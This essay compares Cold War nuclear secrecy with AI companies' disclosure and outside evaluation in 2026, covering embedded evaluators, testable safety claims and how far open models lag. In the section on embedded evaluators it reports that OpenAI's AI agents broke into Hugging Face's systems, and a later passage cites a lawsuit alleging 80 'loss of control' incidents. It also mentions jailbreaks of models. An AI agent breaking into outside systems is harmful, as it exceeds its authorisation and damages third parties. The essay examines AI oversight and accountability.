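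Someone without technical training could do a great deal with such material. Daniel Ford, a 22-year-old economics graduate who had favoured nuclear power, heard rumours of the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study in late 1971 (The Spectator, 1978). *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts how he became a leader of a movement to make the government reconsider its commitment to reactors.

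### Outsiders who got it right

From May 1964 to April 1967, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far people could get without secrets. It paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a working nuclear weapon using only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical help. They spent about three person-years on it. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, though the government has released only a heavily redacted summary of the project.

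The result supports Ray Kidder's side of his argument with Hans Bethe, at least for the older atomic bomb, because a small and inexperienced team managed to put published facts together. It is much weaker evidence on whether outsiders can judge insiders. The three physicists worked with a weapons laboratory's support, and that laboratory's experts told them whether they had succeeded. An independent team with the same design would have had no one to ask, and could have checked it conclusively only by building the bomb and exploding it.

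Independent arms researchers did better at judging policy. In the 1980s, William Arkin and others used congressional testimony, budget papers and other public records to assemble data books on nuclear weapons. The books gave the numbers, types and locations that Defense Secretary Marshall had refused to give Congress in 1951. Readers could then ask whether the country needed so many warheads, or why it kept them in a particular place, without knowing how they worked.

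Nobody outside could be sure the totals were right until the government released its own. In 2010 it announced that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous September. Independent researchers' 2009 estimate was within a hundred of that. Warheads need bases, aircraft, missiles and money, which all leave traces in public records, but the measurements that Teller and Woodruff argued about left almost none. The researchers' success therefore shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a secret programme, but not that they can tell whether its science is sound.

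### Cryptography as a comparison

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. When university researchers began to publish on it, the NSA tried to get some control over their work. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' society that its members' papers might break export rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a university researcher's patent application for an encryption device, then withdrew the order after protests. By 1981 the agency had settled for a voluntary arrangement under which authors could submit papers for review before publication.

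The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that a board of the armed services had requested more than 41,000 patent secrecy orders over 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Most of the system dealt with inventions by the government and its contractors, but the board also watched private inventors, whom its staff called "John Does". According to the committee, these inventors could either publish and give up ownership of the idea, or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order. An academic who cared more about publishing than about patents could therefore avoid an order by publishing, but the born-secret rule offers no such option.

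Researchers in the public field that grew up afterwards could soon check the government's work. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a method that the NSA kept secret. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts, so that police with legal authority could listen. To preserve that access, the chip sent a block of identifying data with every call, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a test. But the test used a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that someone could try random blocks until one passed. The user would then have the government's strong encryption, and the police would have no way to listen.

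Blaze did not know the secret method, but he had equipment that used it and could test how it responded to inputs he chose. He could therefore judge an important part of the design without being able to rebuild the rest. He could not tell from this whether the secret method itself was sound.

Cryptography and nuclear weapons differ in ways besides secrecy that also help outsiders, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that openness produced good outside critics in one field or that secrecy prevented them in the other.

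| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| What a test requires | Special materials and, for full proof, an explosion | A computer, and sometimes a device to examine |
| Who wants the knowledge | Mainly governments | Banks, companies and ordinary users as well |
| How others confirm a mistake | They need secret data or another test | They repeat the attack |
| Harm if an outsider publishes | Could help another state get the weapon | Can expose messages, but also prompts repairs |

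The ease of testing may matter most. Anyone with a computer could join the field, which gave cryptography many critics and made the field harder for the NSA to control. Secrecy might have failed even if Congress had passed a born-secret law for codes.

The encryption weaknesses of late 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because the subject and the experts stayed the same. Cryptographers could judge the attack that Anthropic published, but even security experts struggled to judge the weaknesses whose details the companies withheld. The withheld weaknesses may also have been harder to assess, but the comparison still suggests that secrecy, and not only difficulty, can prevent skilled people from judging a claim. It doesn't show that the companies were wrong to withhold the details while others repaired the systems at risk.

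### What AI companies disclose

The best-known measure of openness in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, their models' basic properties and how people use them. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 41 out of 100 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or 40 according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

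| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

The fall of 17 points overstates how much the companies changed. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, all with low scores (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each). Without those four, the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the drop. An exact comparison is impossible because the 2024 average also included companies that the researchers did not score again.

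Even so, some companies did become less transparent. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer improved, with IBM reaching 95. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and structure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide pressure.

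The scores also come from people with ties to the industry they measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but say that they had already finalised the scores and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The models are also older than those whose release caused the disputes of 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

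The index counts what companies disclose, and a company can score a point for a statement that nobody outside can check. The five companies that publish their models' parameters scored higher on average than the rest, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half. Outsiders can run and test an open-weight model even if its maker tells them little about it, much as Blaze could test a chip without knowing its secret method. With a closed model, they may get a long document but only limited access.

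### Which safety claims an outsider can test

AI laboratories usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. To reproduce a result, an outsider needs the same model, test material and scoring method. The safety claims that Anthropic and OpenAI made about their models in 2026 vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Claim | What an outsider needs | Can the public check it? |
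|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 blocks many harmless requests | An ordinary account | Yes |
| Weaker models could write the same attack code as Fable | Those models and details of the software flaw | Partly, since Anthropic described the case only in outline |
| A new classifier stops the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time | The jailbreak itself | No |
| Mythos 5 attacks software better than nearly all human experts | Access to Mythos 5 | No, only chosen partners have it |
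| GPT-6 Astra reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability | A version that does not refuse such requests | No |

The public can check the claims about inconvenience, but not the ones about danger. The laboratories have a reason for this. If they published the jailbreak so that others could confirm the 99 per cent figure, attackers would have it too. The Atomic Energy Commission had no comparable excuse for its reactor study.

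Outsiders can refute some safety claims more easily than they can confirm them. One successful jailbreak, like the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable, disproves a company's claim that its safeguards hold, but even a hundred failed attempts would not prove the claim. A successful jailbreak also doesn't tell an outsider whether the company knew of the weakness, how it weighed the risk or whether anyone inside objected.

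Those last questions are about a decision, and a company could answer many of them without teaching anyone a dangerous technique. It could publish how many tests it ran, which ones it skipped, what result would have stopped the release and whether its staff disagreed. In the X-ray laser dispute, Congress would have learned more from Woodruff's written objections than it did from the physics. But outsiders would have to trust the company's account of its tests unless someone independent could inspect the records.

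## Can vetted outsiders check the insiders?

Defenders of secrecy answer that the public does not need to inspect the records, because a few vetted people from outside the controlling organisation can be given access to check them on everyone's behalf. A physicist with a clearance can compare an official's claim with the measurements behind it and say publicly whether they agree, without revealing much to foreign weapons designers. Shareholders similarly rely on auditors instead of reading a company's ledgers themselves. Defenders who make this argument accept the critics' main point, that insiders should not be the only judges of their own work.

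In 1979 Judge Warren offered a version of this idea, a mediation panel, and the magazine turned it down. The public still has to decide whether to trust the checkers without being able to redo their work. The history of cleared checkers in the American nuclear programme offers some guidance.

### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could send bills to both houses of Congress, which most joint committees cannot do, and it later gained control over authorising the Commission's spending. Its legal right to know had limits in practice. In 1951, Defense Secretary Marshall refused to give it the weapons figures.

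Access let the committee's members find at least one serious danger. In late 1960 a group of them toured American nuclear bases in Europe, which nobody without a clearance could have done, and found that the United States had only loose control over some weapons assigned to its allies. Their secret report helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit the weapons with electronic locks.

The committee was a much weaker judge of whether the country needed so many weapons and reactors. Critics accused it of becoming the Commission's partner, and several members came from states with large nuclear laboratories or plants. In late 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee pushed the agency to do more, and Senator McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, urged President Truman to go ahead. In 1965 the Commission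 sent a two-page letter instead of its reactor accident study, and Congress still renewed the insurance act that year.

Congressional committees often grow close to the agencies they oversee, whether or not secrets are involved. Members who thought an agriculture committee was too friendly to farmers could call their own witnesses, but few members outside the Joint Committee knew enough to contradict it. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

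### How long plutonium lasts

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how the plutonium parts of nuclear weapons age. Officials had assumed the parts would last about 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and the Energy Department released an unclassified summary. The finding weakened the argument that the country urgently needed a large factory to make replacements.

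The case supports the defenders, because the summary gave readers the number that mattered for the budget and nothing useful about building a weapon. But the laboratories had made the measurements themselves and were already moving towards longer estimates, so JASON mostly confirmed the insiders' newer work, which contradicted an older official assumption. JASON was also willing to support production, and in 2019 it urged the government to resume making the parts as quickly as it could because of the remaining uncertainty about ageing.

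JASON's independence has cost it money. In 2002 DARPA stopped funding the group after JASON refused to accept members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with JASON lapse, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in. The group survived both times because it had more than one customer, and most of its members had university jobs to go back to.

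### The hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance

By 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was a professor and chaired the scientific advisers who opposed the crash programme. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. Kenneth Nichols, formerly General Groves's deputy and by then the Commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges, which listed Oppenheimer's past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

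A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer had no clearance and sometimes had to leave the room, while the Commission's lawyer could read the secret files. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access. The Commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, about a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

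Oppenheimer had associated with communists and had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, so the government's case had some factual basis. But the government also made his advice as a consultant part of the grounds for removing him, and other advisers could conclude that their own advice might be used against them. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been flawed and had broken the Commission's own rules.

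### What a clean report is worth

These cases differ in who chose the checkers, who could take away their access, whether they could publish, and whether their careers depended on the people they were checking. JASON picked its own members, who had other jobs, and its main conclusion was published. Oppenheimer could publish almost nothing about the hydrogen bomb dispute, and the agency he advised could end his access. Members of the Joint Committee answered to voters and no official could dismiss them, but some had political careers tied to the industry.

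The terms matter even when the checker is honest and able. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that an organisation has a serious hidden problem. A checker who would find and report a real problem 80 per cent of the time, and who never raises a false alarm, reports nothing wrong. The chance of a hidden problem is then

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a problem, and short visits, missing records and limits on publication reduce the checker's chance of finding and reporting it to 30 per cent. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem only to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15 per cent. Outsiders without clearance can't see the secret evidence, but they can see the terms of the check, and publishing those terms doesn't reveal any dangerous technique.

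### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

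Time limited the three investigators more than redaction did. They had six days on site, over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they themselves said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this criticism rests on the investigators' own report.

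On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not make all its safety information public, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions, which is the defenders' answer applied to a company.

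The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible and announced on 15 October that METR had started. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

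| Checker | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of the company's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
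| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected test records | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. This is a change from a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

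The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because a company can use a powerful model on its own systems for months before the public sees it. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may be enough to get a fault fixed, but the public won't see the full findings, just as most of Congress was left out in 1986 when GAO secretly briefed four representatives about the X-ray laser.

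### Talking to the staff

A checker can learn a lot from a dissenting employee, as Roy Woodruff's objections to the X-ray laser claims show. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

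Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work essential to the agreement.

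Employees also need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot determine the real reason. But Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

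### METR's report on Anthropic

The best test so far came on 5 November, when METR published two reports on Anthropic. The underlying assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

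METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, and an outsider could not have reached the same view from the public version alone.

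Anthropic allowed this criticism to appear in the month it planned to go public, when bad news could cost it a great deal. It had also kept working with METR after an unfavourable review in May, in which METR (2026) wrote of the company's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This conduct is better evidence of independence than a contract clause, though it covers only one company over a few months.

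The redactions limit what others can do with the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the material was commercially sensitive and might give rivals a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

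As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. But METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is far more useful than the bracketed phrases in GAO's report on the X-ray laser because it shows readers which kinds of evidence are missing. Another expert still can't use it to test whether METR drew the right conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reviewer would help most in those cases.

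### Who pays

METR accepts donations but charges no fees for its assessments, although AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. An evaluator that charges no fees loses no income by writing an unfavorable report, but the company can still deny it further access, without which it has little to evaluate.

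Other arrangements are harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that the firm values its independence.

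Companies also have reasonable grounds for some conditions. They need to screen people who will see sensitive systems, as the government does before it grants a clearance. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A short delay keeps attackers from using a flaw before the company has repaired it. Without a fixed limit, a company could delay publication until a finding no longer mattered.

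### Checkers the companies do not choose

In every arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company being checked decided whom to admit. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, and its staff do not depend on an AI company for their pay. It can also publish test results. But it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements and has no statutory power to demand access, so a company can still refuse.

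The White House accord of 29 September did not change this. Its signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary, and CNBC reported that questions of funding, access and reporting were still open. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI is therefore using assessors it selected, on terms it negotiated, to help meet a promise of independent scrutiny.

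A state can require audits by law, but California so far has not. Its legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report how far they used outside evaluators, though a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

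In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has no say in who investigates for the state, and a plaintiff can normally demand internal documents that no embedded assessor has a right to see. But a judge can seal those documents, as Warren sealed the sensitive affidavits in 1979. Lawsuits also usually examine a danger only after it has caused harm.

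## Can anyone else take the insiders' place?

An evaluator's report may convince the public that an operator is unfit, but it achieves little if nobody else can do the work. A successor needs practical skill, equipment and money as well as facts. Secrecy has kept out some potential successors but not others.

### A rival inside the system

Until 1952 Los Alamos designed every American nuclear weapon. Edward Teller thought it was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, so he and the physicist Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory. The Air Force and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported them. Robert Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers opposed the plan, but the Atomic Energy Commission opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first nuclear tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. Within a few years Livermore was designing the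 warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile.

Livermore gained access to secret weapons information because the government wanted a second laboratory. The people who proposed and approved it already had clearances, its recruits had to get them, and the University of California managed both laboratories. The competition gave officials a second opinion, and two well-informed dissenters, Ray Kidder and Roy Woodruff, worked at Livermore. But Livermore also depended on designing weapons, so it did not give Congress an adviser with less of a stake in building them.

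In 2006, after years of security and management failures at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy ended the University of California's sole control of the laboratory and gave the contract to a company in which the university was a partner. Most of the scientists kept their jobs, since the department could hardly have run the laboratory without them.

A new leader can change the rules. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, repeatedly released information that her department had kept secret. But according to a Federation of American Scientists reviewer who saw her effort up close, her successors were more like her predecessors than like her.

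### Permits for reactors

Before 1954 private firms could see Restricted Data almost exclusively for defence work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 envisaged commercial nuclear power but did not specify how companies would get the secrets they needed. As *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts, the Atomic Energy Commission used its administrative powers to create access permits on 20 April 1955, which let the holder use secret information about civil nuclear energy "in his business, trade or profession". It also created a limited "L" clearance for people who needed only the least sensitive level of secrets.

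These permits let in many outsiders. By 1973 the country had 29 nuclear power plants, and enrichment was the only part of the fuel cycle still entirely in government hands, according to Abajian and Fishman's *Physics Today* article *Supplying enriched uranium*. But permit holders had to accept the Commission's security rules, so they joined the insiders more than they replaced them. In 1957 the nuclear engineering professor V. Lawrence Parsegian told Congress that only a "favored few" knew the current problems of reactor technology, and that the country was expecting new ideas from them alone.

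### Four companies and the centrifuge

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most power reactors and, at much higher concentrations, some bombs. The government enriched uranium in enormous plants that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. Around 1960 several American companies became interested in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that could do the same work in much smaller plants. The Commission feared that other countries could hide such plants. A contractor judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, in a report from the period made public by the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

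At first the Commission extended its permits to centrifuge research. Companies had to give the Commission all their technical data and license their inventions for government use. From April 1961 these terms applied even to companies that wanted none of the Commission's secrets. By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of private industry, and the Commission's staff proposed to end private access.

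In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four complied. This is the clearest example among the nuclear cases of secrecy shutting out possible successors. The Commission did it without a court order, by making a request to companies that depended on its goodwill.

The Commission reversed itself in 1971 and gave seven companies access to its enrichment secrets. In March 1972 its chairman, James Schlesinger, who later brought the *Progressive* case as energy secretary, said private industry should build the next plants. More than a year later, nobody had volunteered to do so. Abajian and Fishman blamed the cost, the risk that the government would keep competing with its own plants, and an antitrust review that every applicant had to pass. Their firm wanted to enter the business, so they had a reason to stress obstacles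 the government could remove.

Their figures still show that a centrifuge plant could be worth building at $240 million to $300 million, whereas a barrier plant of economic size would have cost a little over $1 billion. The centrifuge plant would also use only 10 to 15 per cent as much electricity for the same output. Because centrifuge plants could be small, more companies could have entered the industry, but this also made the technology dangerous to spread.

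The Commission also still kept detailed cost figures secret. Abajian and Fishman counted this among the reasons for the delay, because investors could not properly compare the two methods. The Commission's secrecy had kept four American companies out of the field, but it could not keep out Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which had their own scientists and agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges jointly. Urenco, the company that grew out of their agreement, has run an enrichment plant in New Mexico since 2010.

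### A private process that became secret

The Australian company Silex Systems developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers. From late 1996, the US Enrichment Corporation, which had taken over the government's enrichment business, studied the process as an alternative to AVLIS, the government's own laser method. It later abandoned AVLIS, leaving SILEX as the only laser technology it was considering, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS*.

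In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared parts of the SILEX process to be Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) describes the information as privately generated, so the decision applied the statute's claimed authority over private ideas. An official called the procedure "non-adversarial", and Secrecy News (2001) reported that the owners would not contest it. SILEX was not the only such case. The director of the department's classification office later recalled at least one other, involving a technology similar to AVLIS, and Secrecy News issued a correction.

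The decision did not shut out the owners. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, although the Federation of American Scientists and other arms control advocates had argued that the process made the spread of nuclear weapons harder to control. In April 2016 General Electric-Hitachi announced that it planned to reduce its stake in the venture, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. By March 2024 Silex owned 51 per cent of the venture, which had approval to load uranium for tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment company declines HALEU opportunity, moves forward with testing* (2024).

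The venture was still testing its process more than twenty years after the government classified it, even though the venture had the secrets and, for part of that time, a licence. Weak demand and a lack of money probably held it back more than secrecy did. Secrecy may matter more to the next inventor, who could lose the right to discuss a similar method once it works, while Silex and its partners can continue.

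### How far behind other AI developers are

Nobody needs a clearance to train an AI model, so one measure of whether outsiders could replace the leading laboratories is how quickly they match those laboratories' results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, but the increase is small enough that it might be ordinary variation in the estimates.

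The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the field in which Anthropic and OpenAI have most restricted their models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If that holds, a laboratory that withholds a model's parameters has roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

Other writers think these figures understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an online essay by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The essay also acknowledges that some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance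 gap*, expects open models to be in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Are Open Models Catching Up*. They write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A customer who loses confidence in Anthropic can therefore already switch to a model that no company can withdraw. This replaces Anthropic as a supplier, but anyone who wanted to replace it at the frontier, where it decides what to build and release, would have to train a better model.

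### Money or methods

Epoch's data on training costs help separate the effect of withheld methods from the effect of money. The table shows the amount of computation used to train three models, in units of 10^24 operations.

| Model | Release | Training computation | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

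Moonshot came close to GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation. Epoch calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap. The figures also appear to cover only training, not the experiments before it. Even so, secrecy evidently did not hold Moonshot back for long. Its researchers may have rediscovered the secret methods, read about them or studied released models' answers.

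Former employees also carry methods with them. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who had argued inside OpenAI for sharing less science, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Trade-secret law bars them from taking documents or protected methods, but they can use their general skill anywhere. A weapons designer who quits cannot start a private weapons laboratory. Yet the founders of these companies had been insiders, much as Teller was, and investors took the place of the Atomic Energy Commission in deciding which of them got a laboratory.

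Cost is a bigger barrier to staying at the frontier than methods are. Capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) put planned spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at about $725 billion. Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. Money does not fully explain this lead, since Grok 4 used far more computation than GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Still, a developer with good methods and little money can follow the leaders, but so far none has overtaken them.

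Government decisions can matter as much as either. The June 2026 access order cut off Anthropic's customers in a day, and a similar order could stop a newcomer that depends on American models or cloud services.

### When unreleased models do the research

The companies' own figures suggest that this balance could change. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a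 few days to finish. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

If an unreleased model does much of a laboratory's research, outsiders lack both the laboratory's methods and the model that finds new ones. They also cannot learn from the model's answers. A company with more chips could run more copies of the model, and so do more research as well as more training. The advantages of money and secrecy would then reinforce each other.

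A lag measured in months can hide how much this matters. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for one such measure. If this is rounded to four months, a four-month lead means tasks twice as long, and a six-month lead about 2.8 times as long.

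Suppose the leader's unreleased models then cut its doubling time to two months, while its followers' stays at four. After a year, the length of the tasks the leader can complete has grown 64-fold, and the followers' eightfold. The leader's tasks, which started out twice as long as the followers', are now 16 times as long, and the lag has grown from four months to eight. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes the assumption about the leader plausible, but the estimate doesn't cover the followers.

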